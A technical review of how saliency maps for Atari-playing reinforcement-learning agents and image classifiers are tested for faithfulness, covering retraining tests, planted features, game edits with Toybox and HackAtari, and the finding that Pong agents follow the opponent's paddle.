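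Another option is to start from a blurred version of the image, which is closer to a normal input. *Poly-CAM* (2022) does this, and reports that most earlier work on classifiers did too, to reduce the problem. In an Atari game, blurring would hide the ball but leave the walls visible, so the test would mostly cover small objects. It would probably also favour methods that blur. *Poly-CAM* also calls visual assessment the gold standard for comparing saliency maps, which is hard to accept because a map can look convincing and be wrong about the model.

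### Training again on damaged pictures

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain). They make a saliency map for every picture in the training and test sets, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If the maps found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. Because it was trained on altered pictures, their strangeness should no longer affect its performance much.

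A test on artificial data showed the advantage of retraining. Only 4 of the 16 input features were related to the answer, and the 12 useless ones were removed first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as if the ranking had been good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone. When the models were retrained on real photographs, many popular gradient methods did no better than a random ranking.

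The drawback is that the test no longer uses the model that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

Suppose one of the hint-pixel agents from the first section uses only the hint pixels, and a perfectly faithful map marks only them. If experimenters delete those pixels and train a new agent, it can learn to use the ball and may play just as well, in which case ROAR would give the correct map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues know about this problem with redundant information. They remove different amounts of the picture and expect performance to drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone, but a map that correctly ranks the ball low would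 delay this drop.

ROAR also cannot score a single map, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, and it takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every method and level of damage. Atari agents would require far more computing, because the program would have to draw a map for every screen the new agent trains on. At 2.8 seconds per map, the time Occlusion Sensitivity needed, a million screens would take 32 days. A new agent would also play differently and reach different screens, so its score could change for reasons unrelated to the map. Training the new agent to copy the old agent's Q-values on recorded screens would avoid this problem.

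Even for photographs, a better ROAR score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful map. Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026) prove this with a small example in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Each picture has two pixels that are black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the left one. A map marks the left pixel for some models and the right pixel for others, so it reveals which model it came from. If every map is replaced with one that always marks the left pixel, the new maps contain no information about the model. They still get the best possible ROAR score, because removing the left pixel always destroys the label.

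They then looked for the same effect in three collections of photographs by blurring saliency maps. The blur filter has no access to the model, so it cannot add information about the model to a map. But blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score for ROAD, a variant meant to remove some of ROAR's distortions, in 78 of 81.

Their explanation is that blurred maps remove connected areas, while unblurred ones remove scattered pixels, which a network can often infer from neighbouring pixels. They showed this without using a saliency method. When they removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, a retrained network still classified 71% of the photographs correctly, compared with 28% when they removed half as one random rectangle. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) contains an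 earlier example of the effect. Two rival methods scored slightly better than the paper's own under ROAR, but the gap closed once its maps were smoothed too.

The same trick can raise insertion scores without any retraining. According to *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), blurring a saliency map improved its insertion score and worsened its deletion score. This fits the earlier finding that spread-out maps do well under insertion, and some of RISE's steadiness may come from its smooth masks. Blurring the Occlusion maps and rescoring them would be an easy way to test this.

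### How long the maps take

For most of these methods, the time per map is roughly the number of altered screens multiplied by the time each one takes. On Huber and colleagues' Nvidia GTX Titan X graphics card, a screen with black patches took about 1.6 milliseconds and a screen with a blurred circle took about 3.3. Larger patches need fewer screens, so Noise Sensitivity took 22.84 seconds with a radius of 1 and 0.31 seconds with a radius of 10.

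RISE's running time depends mainly on the number of masks. LIME's is harder to predict because it also depends on the number of superpixels. LIME's slowest settings took 3.87 seconds with SLIC, 12.50 with Quickshift and 33.64 with Felzenszwalb.

RISE was the fastest method in the final comparison, and Occlusion Sensitivity was one of the slower ones. Across the whole range of settings they tried, however, Huber and colleagues call Occlusion Sensitivity the fastest and LIME the slowest. The absolute times also depend on the program and the machine. In the 2021 version, they report 0.79 seconds for RISE with 2,000 masks, which is about a quarter of the time per mask in the later version.

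Larger pictures also change the order of run times. The 2021 version reports that, for a network that recognises emotions in photographs of faces, Occlusion Sensitivity takes 18 seconds, LIME 90, RISE 258 and Noise Sensitivity 293.

### Other comparisons on game agents

The 2021 version also ranked a different method first in Breakout. It used only a black start, measured the chosen action's share after a softmax step, and did not yet include SARFA. Occlusion Sensitivity with black squares came first in all four games, and RISE came second. In Breakout, Occlusion Sensitivity scored 0.361, against 0.291 for LIME, which later came first in both black-start tests in that game. The settings had also changed (Occlusion Sensitivity used 5 × 5 squares in 2021), so the metric may not be the only reason for the reversal.

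On the emotion network, LIME scored highest (0.714), ahead of RISE (0.623) and Occlusion Sensitivity, which this time used grey squares (0.570). A method that does well on Atari screens may therefore not be the best for photographs.

In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared attribution methods by trying to predict the agent's action from the maps, without uncovering any pixels. For each object on the screen, such as a piece of food in Pac-Man, they found the action with the highest attribution score. They then predicted the action that was most common among the objects within a certain distance of the player. A second version counted all objects but gave distant ones less weight. Agreement is the share of states in which the prediction matched the agent's action.

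The table lists agreement for the distance limit first and for the weighted version second. The simplified Pac-Man is a small grid game in which the agent directly receives the positions of all objects.

| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Best of three gradient methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified Pac-Man | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.30 / 0.29 |
| Atari Pac-Man | 0.40 / 0.32 | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.38 / 0.18 |
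| Space Invaders | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.33 |
| Breakout | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.44 / 0.32 |

Chen and colleagues recommend occlusion, which had the highest agreement in six of these eight comparisons. The evidence for occlusion is strong only in the simplified Pac-Man, where gradient methods did little better than guessing one of four directions. In Breakout, occlusion's lead over the gradient methods was 0.02 or less, and in both versions of Space Invaders it scored lower than they did.

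The three Atari games used actor-critic agents that Greydanus and colleagues had already trained, so occlusion's good results extend beyond DQNs. But agreement is only an indirect measure of fidelity, because it also depends on the rule that turns the maps into a prediction. The best agreement for an Atari game is 0.46, so the prediction was wrong more than half the time. The maps may have been inaccurate, or the agent may not choose its moves by counting nearby objects.

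SARFA scored lower than occlusion in a test about the choice of action, even though it did very well on the advantage in the later benchmark. The likely reason is that Chen and colleagues applied occlusion to the softmax outputs, which turns the occlusion score into SARFA's Δp. The two methods then differ mainly in K, the term for changes among the other actions, and adding K appears to have made the predictions worse.

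Chen and colleagues also noticed the effect in individual maps of the simplified Pac-Man. While there was plenty of food, SARFA and occlusion gave similar results. Near the end of a game, when little food was left, SARFA began to link nearby food with directions other than the one the agent took. They suspect K dominates the score in these states but could not explain why the amount of food should affect it.

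## Do the maps find a feature known in advance to matter?

Insertion tests score a map by how the agent responds to damaged screens. Experimenters can avoid such screens by adding an artificial feature to the input before training and making sure the model learns to rely on it. They then know at least one feature that a faithful map has to mark. The hint pixels from the first section are such a feature.

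### Agents that read the answer off the screen

Greydanus and colleagues added hints to the screen in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. Each action had its own position at the top, and only the position for the expert agent's most probable action lit up. Copying the expert from these frames is supervised learning, because the expert supplies the right answer for every frame.

A control group trained the same way, except that the hint pixels had random values, so these agents had to rely on the game itself. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all agents scored at or above human level on average. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the Noise Sensitivity maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games.

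The control group makes this result more convincing because both groups saw dots in the same place, and a method that only marks bright dots would have marked them for both. The maps must therefore contain some information about what the agents had learned. In an earlier workshop version, Greydanus and colleagues call the example contrived, but say it was meant partly to validate the maps in a more controlled setting.

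It is less certain that the agents with true hints relied on them. Greydanus and colleagues describe the hint pixels as regions "that we already know to be important", but the control agents reached human level without useful hints. An agent with true hints could also have learned the game and ignored the dots, though this is unlikely because reading a dot is much easier than learning Breakout. Showing a trained agent false hints would directly test whether it follows them, but Greydanus and colleagues report no such test. Part of the evidence that the hints matter therefore comes from the maps, which the experiment was supposed to validate.

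The experiment also doesn't establish what the rest of the map should look like, so it can detect a map that misses the hints but not one that marks too much. In some frames, the maps of the agents with true hints marked the ball as well. This could be an error, but it could also be correct. The hint is the same whether the expert gives its favourite action a probability of 90% or 40%. If the agents had to predict the expert's full list of probabilities, the ball could help them tell these cases apart.

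The hints were also easy to find. They were small dots at the edge of the screen, and small dots suit Noise Sensitivity particularly well because blurring affects them more than large, even areas. Greydanus and colleagues tested only their own method and compared the maps by eye, so the result can't be used to rank methods.

### What 31 students made of the maps

The students, all from Oregon State University, watched videos of two Breakout agents, one trained with true hints and one from the control group. They answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, they responded as follows (the numbers of students follow from the published percentages):

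| | Can't tell | Agent with true hints | Control agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video only | 16.1% (5) | 48.4% (15) | 35.5% (11) |
| Video with maps | 16.1% (5) | 25.8% (8) | 58.1% (18) |

With the maps, seven more students chose the control agent. Students generally explained the switch in their written answers by saying that the other agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

The students also named the piece of visual information that each agent mainly used. Without maps, 67.7% named the ball for the agent with true hints, and 41.9% named it for the control agent. With maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels for the agent with true hints, and the share who named the ball for the control agent fell to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues think that share fell because the maps showed the control agent tracking the paddle, the ball and the bricks at the same time.

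The strength of this evidence depends on how many students switched in each direction, which can't be determined from the percentages. If seven switched to the control agent and nobody switched away, a result this one-sided would occur by chance 1.6% of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the figure is 9%. All students saw the maps second, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so some students might have changed their minds even without the maps.

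The study measured whether people can read a map, not whether the map is accurate. If a bug had swapped the two agents' maps, the students would presumably have switched to the wrong agent. The workshop version nevertheless counts the survey as evidence that the maps correctly reflect the agents' attention.

### Pasted dogs and random labels

Researchers have used planted features to score saliency maps for image classifiers. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 pictures of each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, both on the same 100,000 pictures. A pasted dog should matter more to the object network than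 to the scene network, though nobody knows exactly how much it matters to either.

Yang and Kim confirmed this by removing parts of the pictures:

| Network | Full picture | Only the part it should use | Only the other part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object network | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene network | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%, so neither network could do its task from the other part alone.

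One of three scores for saliency methods, the model contrast score, is the average score of the object's pixels on the object network's map minus their average on the scene network's map. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the contrast is 0.4. A method that always produces a dark map gets 0, but it would get a perfect score on a test that only checked whether irrelevant objects scored low.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the share of pictures in which a region scores lower with a pasted object than without it, and about 50% is expected by chance. The input independence rate uses a picture of a dog that a program has adjusted until adding it to a scene barely changes the network's outputs. It is the share of pictures in which adding this dog changes the region's average score by less than 10%.

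Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, did well on all three scores. Plain gradients did well on the two input scores but scored low on contrast. Most of the other methods gave the functionless dog much higher saliency than the original region in over 80% of pictures. Yang and Kim didn't test any perturbation methods, so their ranking doesn't apply to the Atari comparison.

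Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network may ignore a planted feature if the rest of the picture is enough to classify it. They examined another collection of pictures, in which the background always reveals whether the animal is a dog or a bird. A network trained on these pictures did well with the background alone and also with the animal alone, so a map that marks the animal may be right, although the collection's makers had claimed that a correct map marks only the background.

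This objection is weaker against BAM, because Yang and Kim measured accuracy without the planted feature. When a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in all ten scenes, removing it lowered the accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The hint-pixel experiment includes no such measurement.

Zhou and colleagues make the planted feature necessary for high accuracy. They take pictures of two bird species, keep each label with probability r and swap it otherwise. At r = 0.5, the species gives no information about the label. They then alter the pictures according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to one class. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With 200 test pictures and r = 0.5, the chance of such a network reaching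 95% is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so high accuracy practically proves that the network uses the watermark.

Their score is the share of a map's total that falls on the altered region F:

Attr%(F) = (sum of |s| over the pixels in F) / (sum of |s| over all pixels)

where s is a pixel's score. They trained 100 networks at r = 0.5 with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Of these networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. A faithful map of such a network should put almost its whole score on the altered region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP was the best, with an average of 69% on regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would get 40%. LIME was also among the methods.

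The region F includes places where a watermark could have been, because a network can recognise one class by its lack of a watermark. Maps often found a present watermark more easily than a missing one. Zhou and colleagues point out that perturbation methods such as LIME can hide a watermark more easily than they can construct one. The same applies to hint pixels. The agent can also infer something about the expert's action from an unlit position, but painting a dark position black changes nothing.

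When r is above 0.5, the bird regains some predictive value, and a network may reasonably use both features. For these cases, Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors. For a nearly perfect network, it assigns the altered region a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 70% at r = 0.8. SHAP approximates Shapley values, but the share it gave the altered region fell as expected with rising r only for watermarks.

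Making the alteration more visible didn't consistently raise the scores either, again except for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP was therefore weaker on faint watermarks, which people are most likely to overlook. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any method before using it, by training a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that the method marks that feature.

They also tested attention weights, the most common source of saliency maps for agents in Saulières's count. In beer reviews where only the articles ("a" or "the") revealed the label, a network reached over 97% accuracy but gave the articles only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. This was a text model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to game agents, but it is a reason to test their attention maps on a known feature too.

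### Planting a feature in a game

Huber and colleagues see two obstacles to doing this with agents. There is no ready-made set of frames to alter, and delayed rewards make it unclear how an agent should react to an added feature.

The hint pixels show that the first obstacle is mostly practical, because a program can add the feature to every frame before the agent sees it. This takes extra work because the expert must also process each frame. The planted feature may also change how the agent plays and therefore which screens it reaches, but experimenters can draw both groups' maps on the same recorded frames.

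Delayed reward makes it harder to say which features a map should mark. Suppose a light at the top of the screen means that a bonus will appear at the left edge in 50 steps, and the agent needs 20 steps to get there. The agent can go right for one step and still reach the bonus in time, so the light raises the Q-values of left and right equally. A map of the state value should therefore mark the light, but a map of the current choice should not, even though the agent's plan depends on it. If the agent is still in the same place 30 steps later, it has to go left immediately to arrive in time, so a map of the choice should then mark the light too.

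Agents that copy an expert avoid this problem because the expert has already accounted for the future. The hint-pixel experiment therefore shows that planted features can work for an immediate choice in a game, but it doesn't resolve the objection about long-term decisions.

The method of Zhou and colleagues could make the hint-pixel test stricter. Experimenters would replace the expert's action with a random one, both in the hint and in the answer the agent must learn. With nine equally likely actions, an agent that ignored the hints would be right one time in nine, so high accuracy would show that the agent uses the hints.

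A similar test is possible with real reinforcement learning. The experimenter switches off the game's own rewards, displays a randomly chosen action at each step, and gives the agent 1 point whenever it takes that action. If the game never ends and each step's reward counts for 1% less than the previous step's, the displayed action has a Q-value of 100 and every other action has a Q-value of 99. Nothing else on the screen affects these values. But if the agent could lose its last life, the ghosts could matter too, because dying would end the rewards. It would then be uncertain which features a saliency map should highlight.

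A fair comparison would also have to allow for each method's resolution. Noise Sensitivity blurs a wide area around each point, so the rows below the hints get high scores too. If the hints form a strip one pixel high at the upper edge, the agent uses nothing else, and its outputs change in proportion to the amount of blur mixed in, then only about 20% of the total score falls on the strip. This is far more than the strip's 1.25% share of an 80 × 80 screen, but far below the 100% that Zhou and colleagues' score would require.

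### A second ball in Pong

Beylier and colleagues came closer to planting a feature in ordinary reinforcement learning by building three versions of Pong. The first has one ball and the usual rewards. The second adds a second ball that never earns a reward. In the third, the agent gains a point each time it hits the second ball and loses one each time it misses. Agents would presumably use the first ball in all three versions and the second ball mainly in the third, but Beylier and colleagues set no target values for how much attention each ball should get.

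They measured attention with layer-wise relevance propagation. It first divides the agent's output among the 512 neurons of the last hidden layer, and they keep the neurons responsible for 90% of the total. They then trace each neuron k back to the pixels and add up the pixels of each object o:

h(o) = average over 50 inputs of the sum over k of R(k) · R(o, k)

R(k) is the neuron's share of the output and R(o, k) is the object's share of the neuron.

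Beylier and colleagues compared 50 agents per version of the game. Agents trained with an unrewarded second ball concentrated on the first ball but still paid some attention to the second. Agents that earned points with the second ball concentrated on that one. The two groups' profiles were almost completely separate (0.97 on a scale where 1 means complete separation). The p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with the 99 random reshufflings they used.

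Beylier and colleagues also tested 20 agents per version in 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention. Those trained with the unrewarded ball still sometimes went for it, so the researchers conclude that these agents had misallocated some attention to an irrelevant object.

However, the second ball may be relevant. Both balls start in the middle with the same horizontal direction and opposite vertical directions. In the version with the unrewarded ball, they also follow the same rules of movement, so they mirror each other until one meets a paddle, and the agent can work out the first ball's height from the second's. A map that marks the second ball may therefore show a sensible use of redundant information.

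The agents may also confuse the two balls. One is white and the other yellow, but the agents receive greyscale images, where the usual conversion gives the balls brightness values of 236 and about 226. Beylier and colleagues found the same preferences after swapping the colours, but this is less informative than it sounds because the swap changes little in what the agents see.

The design provides a relative ground truth like BAM's, in that the second ball should matter more when it earns points. The maps match this expectation, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the second ball also moves differently in the rewarded version, where it passes through the opponent's paddle. The reward also doesn't determine how much attention each ball should get, so the experiment can't show whether a map's exact percentages are right.

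Beylier and colleagues repeated the measurements with plain gradients, a smoothed version of gradients and an adapted form of Noise Sensitivity. All three gave the same ball the higher score, though the difference was less distinct, and put more than 60% of their total score on the background. These versions measure changes in the last hidden layer, not the output layer, so they would mark the second ball even if it changed the hidden layer without affecting the output. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the second ball affects the agent's choices.

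Size may also distort the measurements. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the ball's size, it got substantially more attention even before training, when no agent could have learned to use it. A similar problem would affect any comparison between a small planted feature and a large object.

Their paper also says that *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses saliency maps to illustrate how agents rely on misleading features that happen to correlate with reward. This is closer to the hint-pixel experiment than to a numerical benchmark.

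Beylier and colleagues created a clearer need for one feature in a task outside Atari, where a simulated human arm presses one of four buttons. If the buttons stay in place, the agent can find them by the position of its joints. In another version the buttons move at random during training, so the agent has to see them to press them reliably. Agents trained with moving buttons paid more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009, with ten agents per version). With plain gradients the difference was in the same direction but inconclusive. However, the agents with moving buttons largely failed to learn the task, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for the others, so their scores don't prove that they used the position of the buttons. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, can infer that their networks use the watermark because those networks solve a task that is impossible without it.

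## Do explanations drawn from the maps survive changes to the game?

Planting a feature works only if the experimenters also control the training. Atrey and colleagues tested ordinary agents instead. They turned people's interpretations of saliency maps into predictions, changed the game after training, and checked whether the predictions came true.

### How a bright patch becomes an explanation

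The 46 published claims from their review, mentioned in the first section, rest on four types of map:

| Type of map | Claims | Also explain the behaviour | Add further evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object saliency | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

More than half of these claims come from two papers, so they are less representative than a reader might assume from their number. In the appendix's full list, 17 come from a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues and 8 from one by Greydanus and colleagues.

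The three claims with further evidence were all checked by observing what the agent did. Annasamy and Sycara made two of them. They suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route it had taken in training, and the agent did not eat it. They also inverted the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues made the third claim, that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. When they let it play, it mostly died of suffocation.

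Atrey and colleagues call many of the other claims unfalsifiable, meaning that no experiment could show them to be false. Their example is also from Seaquest, where a 2016 paper explained a bright spot on a diver by writing that the agent "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy and shot at it. It is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood. They also list the claim that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it has few cars left to overtake.

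"Unfalsifiable" may be too strong for the claim about the diver. If the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should hardly change its action scores. But the original claim doesn't include this or any other prediction. Atrey and colleagues also suspect a bias: people understand games as objects that act on each other, so they expect a bright patch on a paddle to mean that the agent has a concept of a paddle.

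### Changing the game instead of the picture

Their remedy was to write each claim as the chain from the first section (salient objects, learned representation, behaviour) and then test it. They watched episodes with the maps, noted patterns that were atypical, interesting or popular, and wrote three claims. For each claim, they changed the object it concerned and measured the saliency in a box around it. The network is fixed after training, so they expected the map to highlight an object in the same way as long as its meaning in the game stayed the same.

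They made the changes with Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that the workshop paper *ToyBox* (2018) introduced. An experimenter can pause a game at any point, export its state (including the positions of all objects and the score), edit it and resume play, as Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) explain in *Toybox*.

If a program only paints over an enemy in one frame, the enemy can still kill the player, and it reappears in the next frame. Deleting the enemy from the game's state removes it from all later frames too, and the game draws the new screen without half-erased figures. The agent can then play on for hundreds of steps, which is necessary for testing a claim about behaviour.

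Atrey and colleagues call a change to the pixels alone a "distortion". A "semantics-preserving" change alters the game's state but keeps the concept under study. Mirroring the board, for example, leaves a tunnel intact. A "fat-hand" change also alters the concept, for example by teleporting the player.

Editing the state can produce a screen that the game can draw but that the agent never saw in training, such as one with a score of 3,000 at the start of a game. The experimenter also has to know the game's rules. Tosch and colleagues inferred that the enemies in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, follow a fixed list of positions, so an enemy that the experimenter moves will jump back to its usual route at the next step.

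Toybox also only imitates the original games, because their source code is not available. Tosch and colleagues checked the imitation by training ten agents per game with each of three learning algorithms and comparing their scores with those of agents trained on the originals. The scores and rankings were similar for Breakout and Amidar. They could not compare scores for Space Invaders, because Toybox contains only the game's first level.

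Atrey and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar. They generated gradient, Noise Sensitivity and object saliency maps from the same altered states.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Clearing a column of bricks opens a tunnel that lets the ball bounce around above the wall and remove many bricks quickly. This makes the popular explanation that agents aim for tunnels sound reasonable.

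Atrey and colleagues took a frame whose saliency map was bright at a tunnel and mirrored the bricks from left to right, with and without mirroring the ball and paddle. They also slid the bricks sideways, with and without moving the ball and paddle to the left. If the agent aims at tunnels, the bright patch should move with the tunnel.

The tunnel did not reliably keep its original saliency when the researchers moved the bricks. It was brighter on the map after the bricks moved right and dimmer after they moved left, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The researchers conclude that the saliency depends heavily on the tunnel's position, so seeing a tunnel form and then light up doesn't show that the tunnel caused the brightness. They report no statistical test for this experiment.

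The result counts against the claim that the agent responds to tunnels wherever they are, but it doesn't show that the maps are wrong. The final layers of such a network have separate weights for different parts of the screen, so an agent could learn to use a tunnel on the right and ignore one on the left. A faithful map of that agent would change when the tunnel moves.

Atrey and colleagues also did not test the last part of the claim, because they measured the saliency of the moved tunnel and not whether the agent aimed at it. Tosch and colleagues had tested whether an agent trained with a different algorithm, PPO, aimed at tunnels. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column so that one hit would complete a tunnel, then measured how long the agent took to hit the brick.

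The agent cleared one column in the centre very quickly. It took slightly longer to clear the column to the left and some bricks at the upper left. The remaining bricks all took about equally long. In observed play, the ball went to the same predictable places whatever the bricks looked like. This agent's behaviour depended on location, as the other agent's maps did. This gives some reason to think the maps were right and the popular explanation was wrong, though only a test of both on the same agent could settle it.

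### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player must walk along every passage while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. They suspected that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route, which is possible because the game always runs the same way.

The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the reward and the score's saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early. But the score's saliency stayed close to what it was in the unaltered game.

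They then correlated the two differences from the unaltered game, the one in reward and the one in saliency:

| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Noise Sensitivity | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

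Their text calls all but one of the object saliency correlations insignificant, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This makes little difference, because even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only 8% of the variation. The p-values are also too low, since they match a calculation that treats 1,000 consecutive steps as independent. Part of the correlation may also be an artefact. After an agent died, the researchers set its saliency to 0 and kept its reward constant, so both could fall below the original at the same time.

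Atrey and colleagues conclude that the same saliency is compatible with very different play. This is true even of a perfectly faithful map, which shows how much the score matters to the agent but not how the agent uses it. In an invented example, the Q-values of left and right are 2 and 1 when the score display shows 100. They are 1 and 2 when it shows 7, and both are 1 when it is covered. Covering the display lowers the best action's Q-value by 1 whether it shows 100 or 7, so the score is equally salient, but the agent goes left at 100 and right at 7.

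The experiment also supports the maps in one respect, since they marked the score as important and changing it did change how the agent played. A player doesn't need the score to choose a move in Amidar, so someone judging the maps by the game's rules would have called the emphasis on the score an error. Editing the score in the same way would show whether the Pac-Man agent of Huber and colleagues ignores it when choosing a move.

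### Enemies near and far

The third claim was that enemies become salient when they come near the player, because the agent has learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded each of the five enemies' saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again.

They report no correlation between distance and saliency for any of the three types of map, but their tables are less clear. For Noise Sensitivity, the correlations in normal play lie between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies, so closer enemies tended to be brighter. This may have little to do with danger. Because the blur is wide, an enemy next to the player picks up some of the brightness of the player's figure, which is almost always salient.

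When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlation for Noise Sensitivity was −0.13 for one enemy (p = 0.01) and not significant for the other four. None of the five correlations for object saliency was significant. The table gives 0 for every slope, correlation and p-value for gradient maps. A correlation of exactly 0 would have a p-value of 1, so these entries look more like a failed calculation than a result.

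The claim that enemies light up because they are close therefore has little support. But a faithful map should show such an effect only if the agent responds to how close enemies are. Tosch and colleagues gave the enemies in Amidar new ways of moving, including random turns and chasing the player on sight, and let them start close to the player. An actor-critic agent did surprisingly well at first, but only by using up its jumps, which let the player get past enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly unless the enemies followed their usual routes. Tosch and colleagues suggest that their agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. If the agent in the saliency experiment was similar, a faithful map would show no effect of distance.

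### Wrong map or wrong reader?

Huber and colleagues make the same point in general terms. When a claim fails, the map may not match the agent's reasoning, or a person may have misread a map that does. They also object that forming and checking each claim by inspecting maps takes people a great deal of effort.

The first objection is correct, and in all three experiments a misreading of the map could explain the failure. To check this, experimenters would have to compare the map with the effect of the change on the agent's outputs. If they delete an enemy from the game and the action scores stay the same, a map that marked this enemy as important was probably wrong. If the scores change as much as the map suggested and the claim still fails, the reader misread the map. The score experiment comes closest to this comparison, because it recorded both saliency and play.

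The objection about effort is only partly right. Someone has to think of each claim and design a suitable change to the game, whereas the insertion metric scores thousands of maps without anyone looking at them. But nobody had to look at maps to check the Amidar claims either, because a program averaged the saliency in each box and the researchers compared the numbers. A separate limitation is that three claims, chosen because they stood out, can't show how often such claims fail.

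Atrey and colleagues are right that a saliency map alone cannot establish a claim about objects or behaviour, and better insertion scores would not change this. A map could rank every pixel correctly without revealing whether the agent aims at tunnels. They sensibly advise treating maps as a source of hypotheses to test. They go further and write that the maps cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between game concepts and behaviour, but in their own experiment with the score, a map marked something that did affect behaviour.

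They also point out that the procedure works poorly for repeated changes if the agent has a memory, because the agent may remember earlier ones. This limitation applies to the recurrent agents for which Greydanus and colleagues developed Noise Sensitivity.

### Altering the original games

Toybox covers only three games, because programmers have to rebuild each one. Later researchers altered the original games through the console's working memory, which holds the positions and colours of a game's objects. OCAtari, a tool by Delfosse and colleagues, reads this memory and lists the objects on the screen. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) then overwrites the memory while the game runs.

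Changing a game through its memory requires finding the right cell. Pong, for example, stores the opponent's position in cells 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. The 2024 version offered 50 variations of 16 games, which also work with agents already trained on the originals.

The best-known result concerns Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces an agent that chooses its actions with a readable decision tree. The tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle mainly by the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 0.996.

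They then tested ordinary deep agents in a version where the opponent plays but is invisible, and the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. In the *HackAtari* experiments, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, which should make the game no harder. PPO agents trained on normal Pong fell from an average of 16.0 points to −12.6 in this version, while agents trained on it reached 18.1. This also supports Greydanus and colleagues' suspicion, based on a saliency map, that their own Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent.

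Saliency maps of the deep agents had marked the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, which looks like a sensible understanding of Pong. Delfosse and colleagues therefore question both the faithfulness and the level of detail of such maps. The complaint about detail is justified, because marking the opponent's paddle doesn't show whether the agent is aiming past it or using it to locate the ball. The case against faithfulness is weaker, because the maps marked the opponent's paddle and the agents did turn out to depend on it. Marking the ball would be an error only if the agents ignored it, which one could test by hiding the ball and leaving the opponent visible. Delfosse and colleagues also judged these maps by eye.

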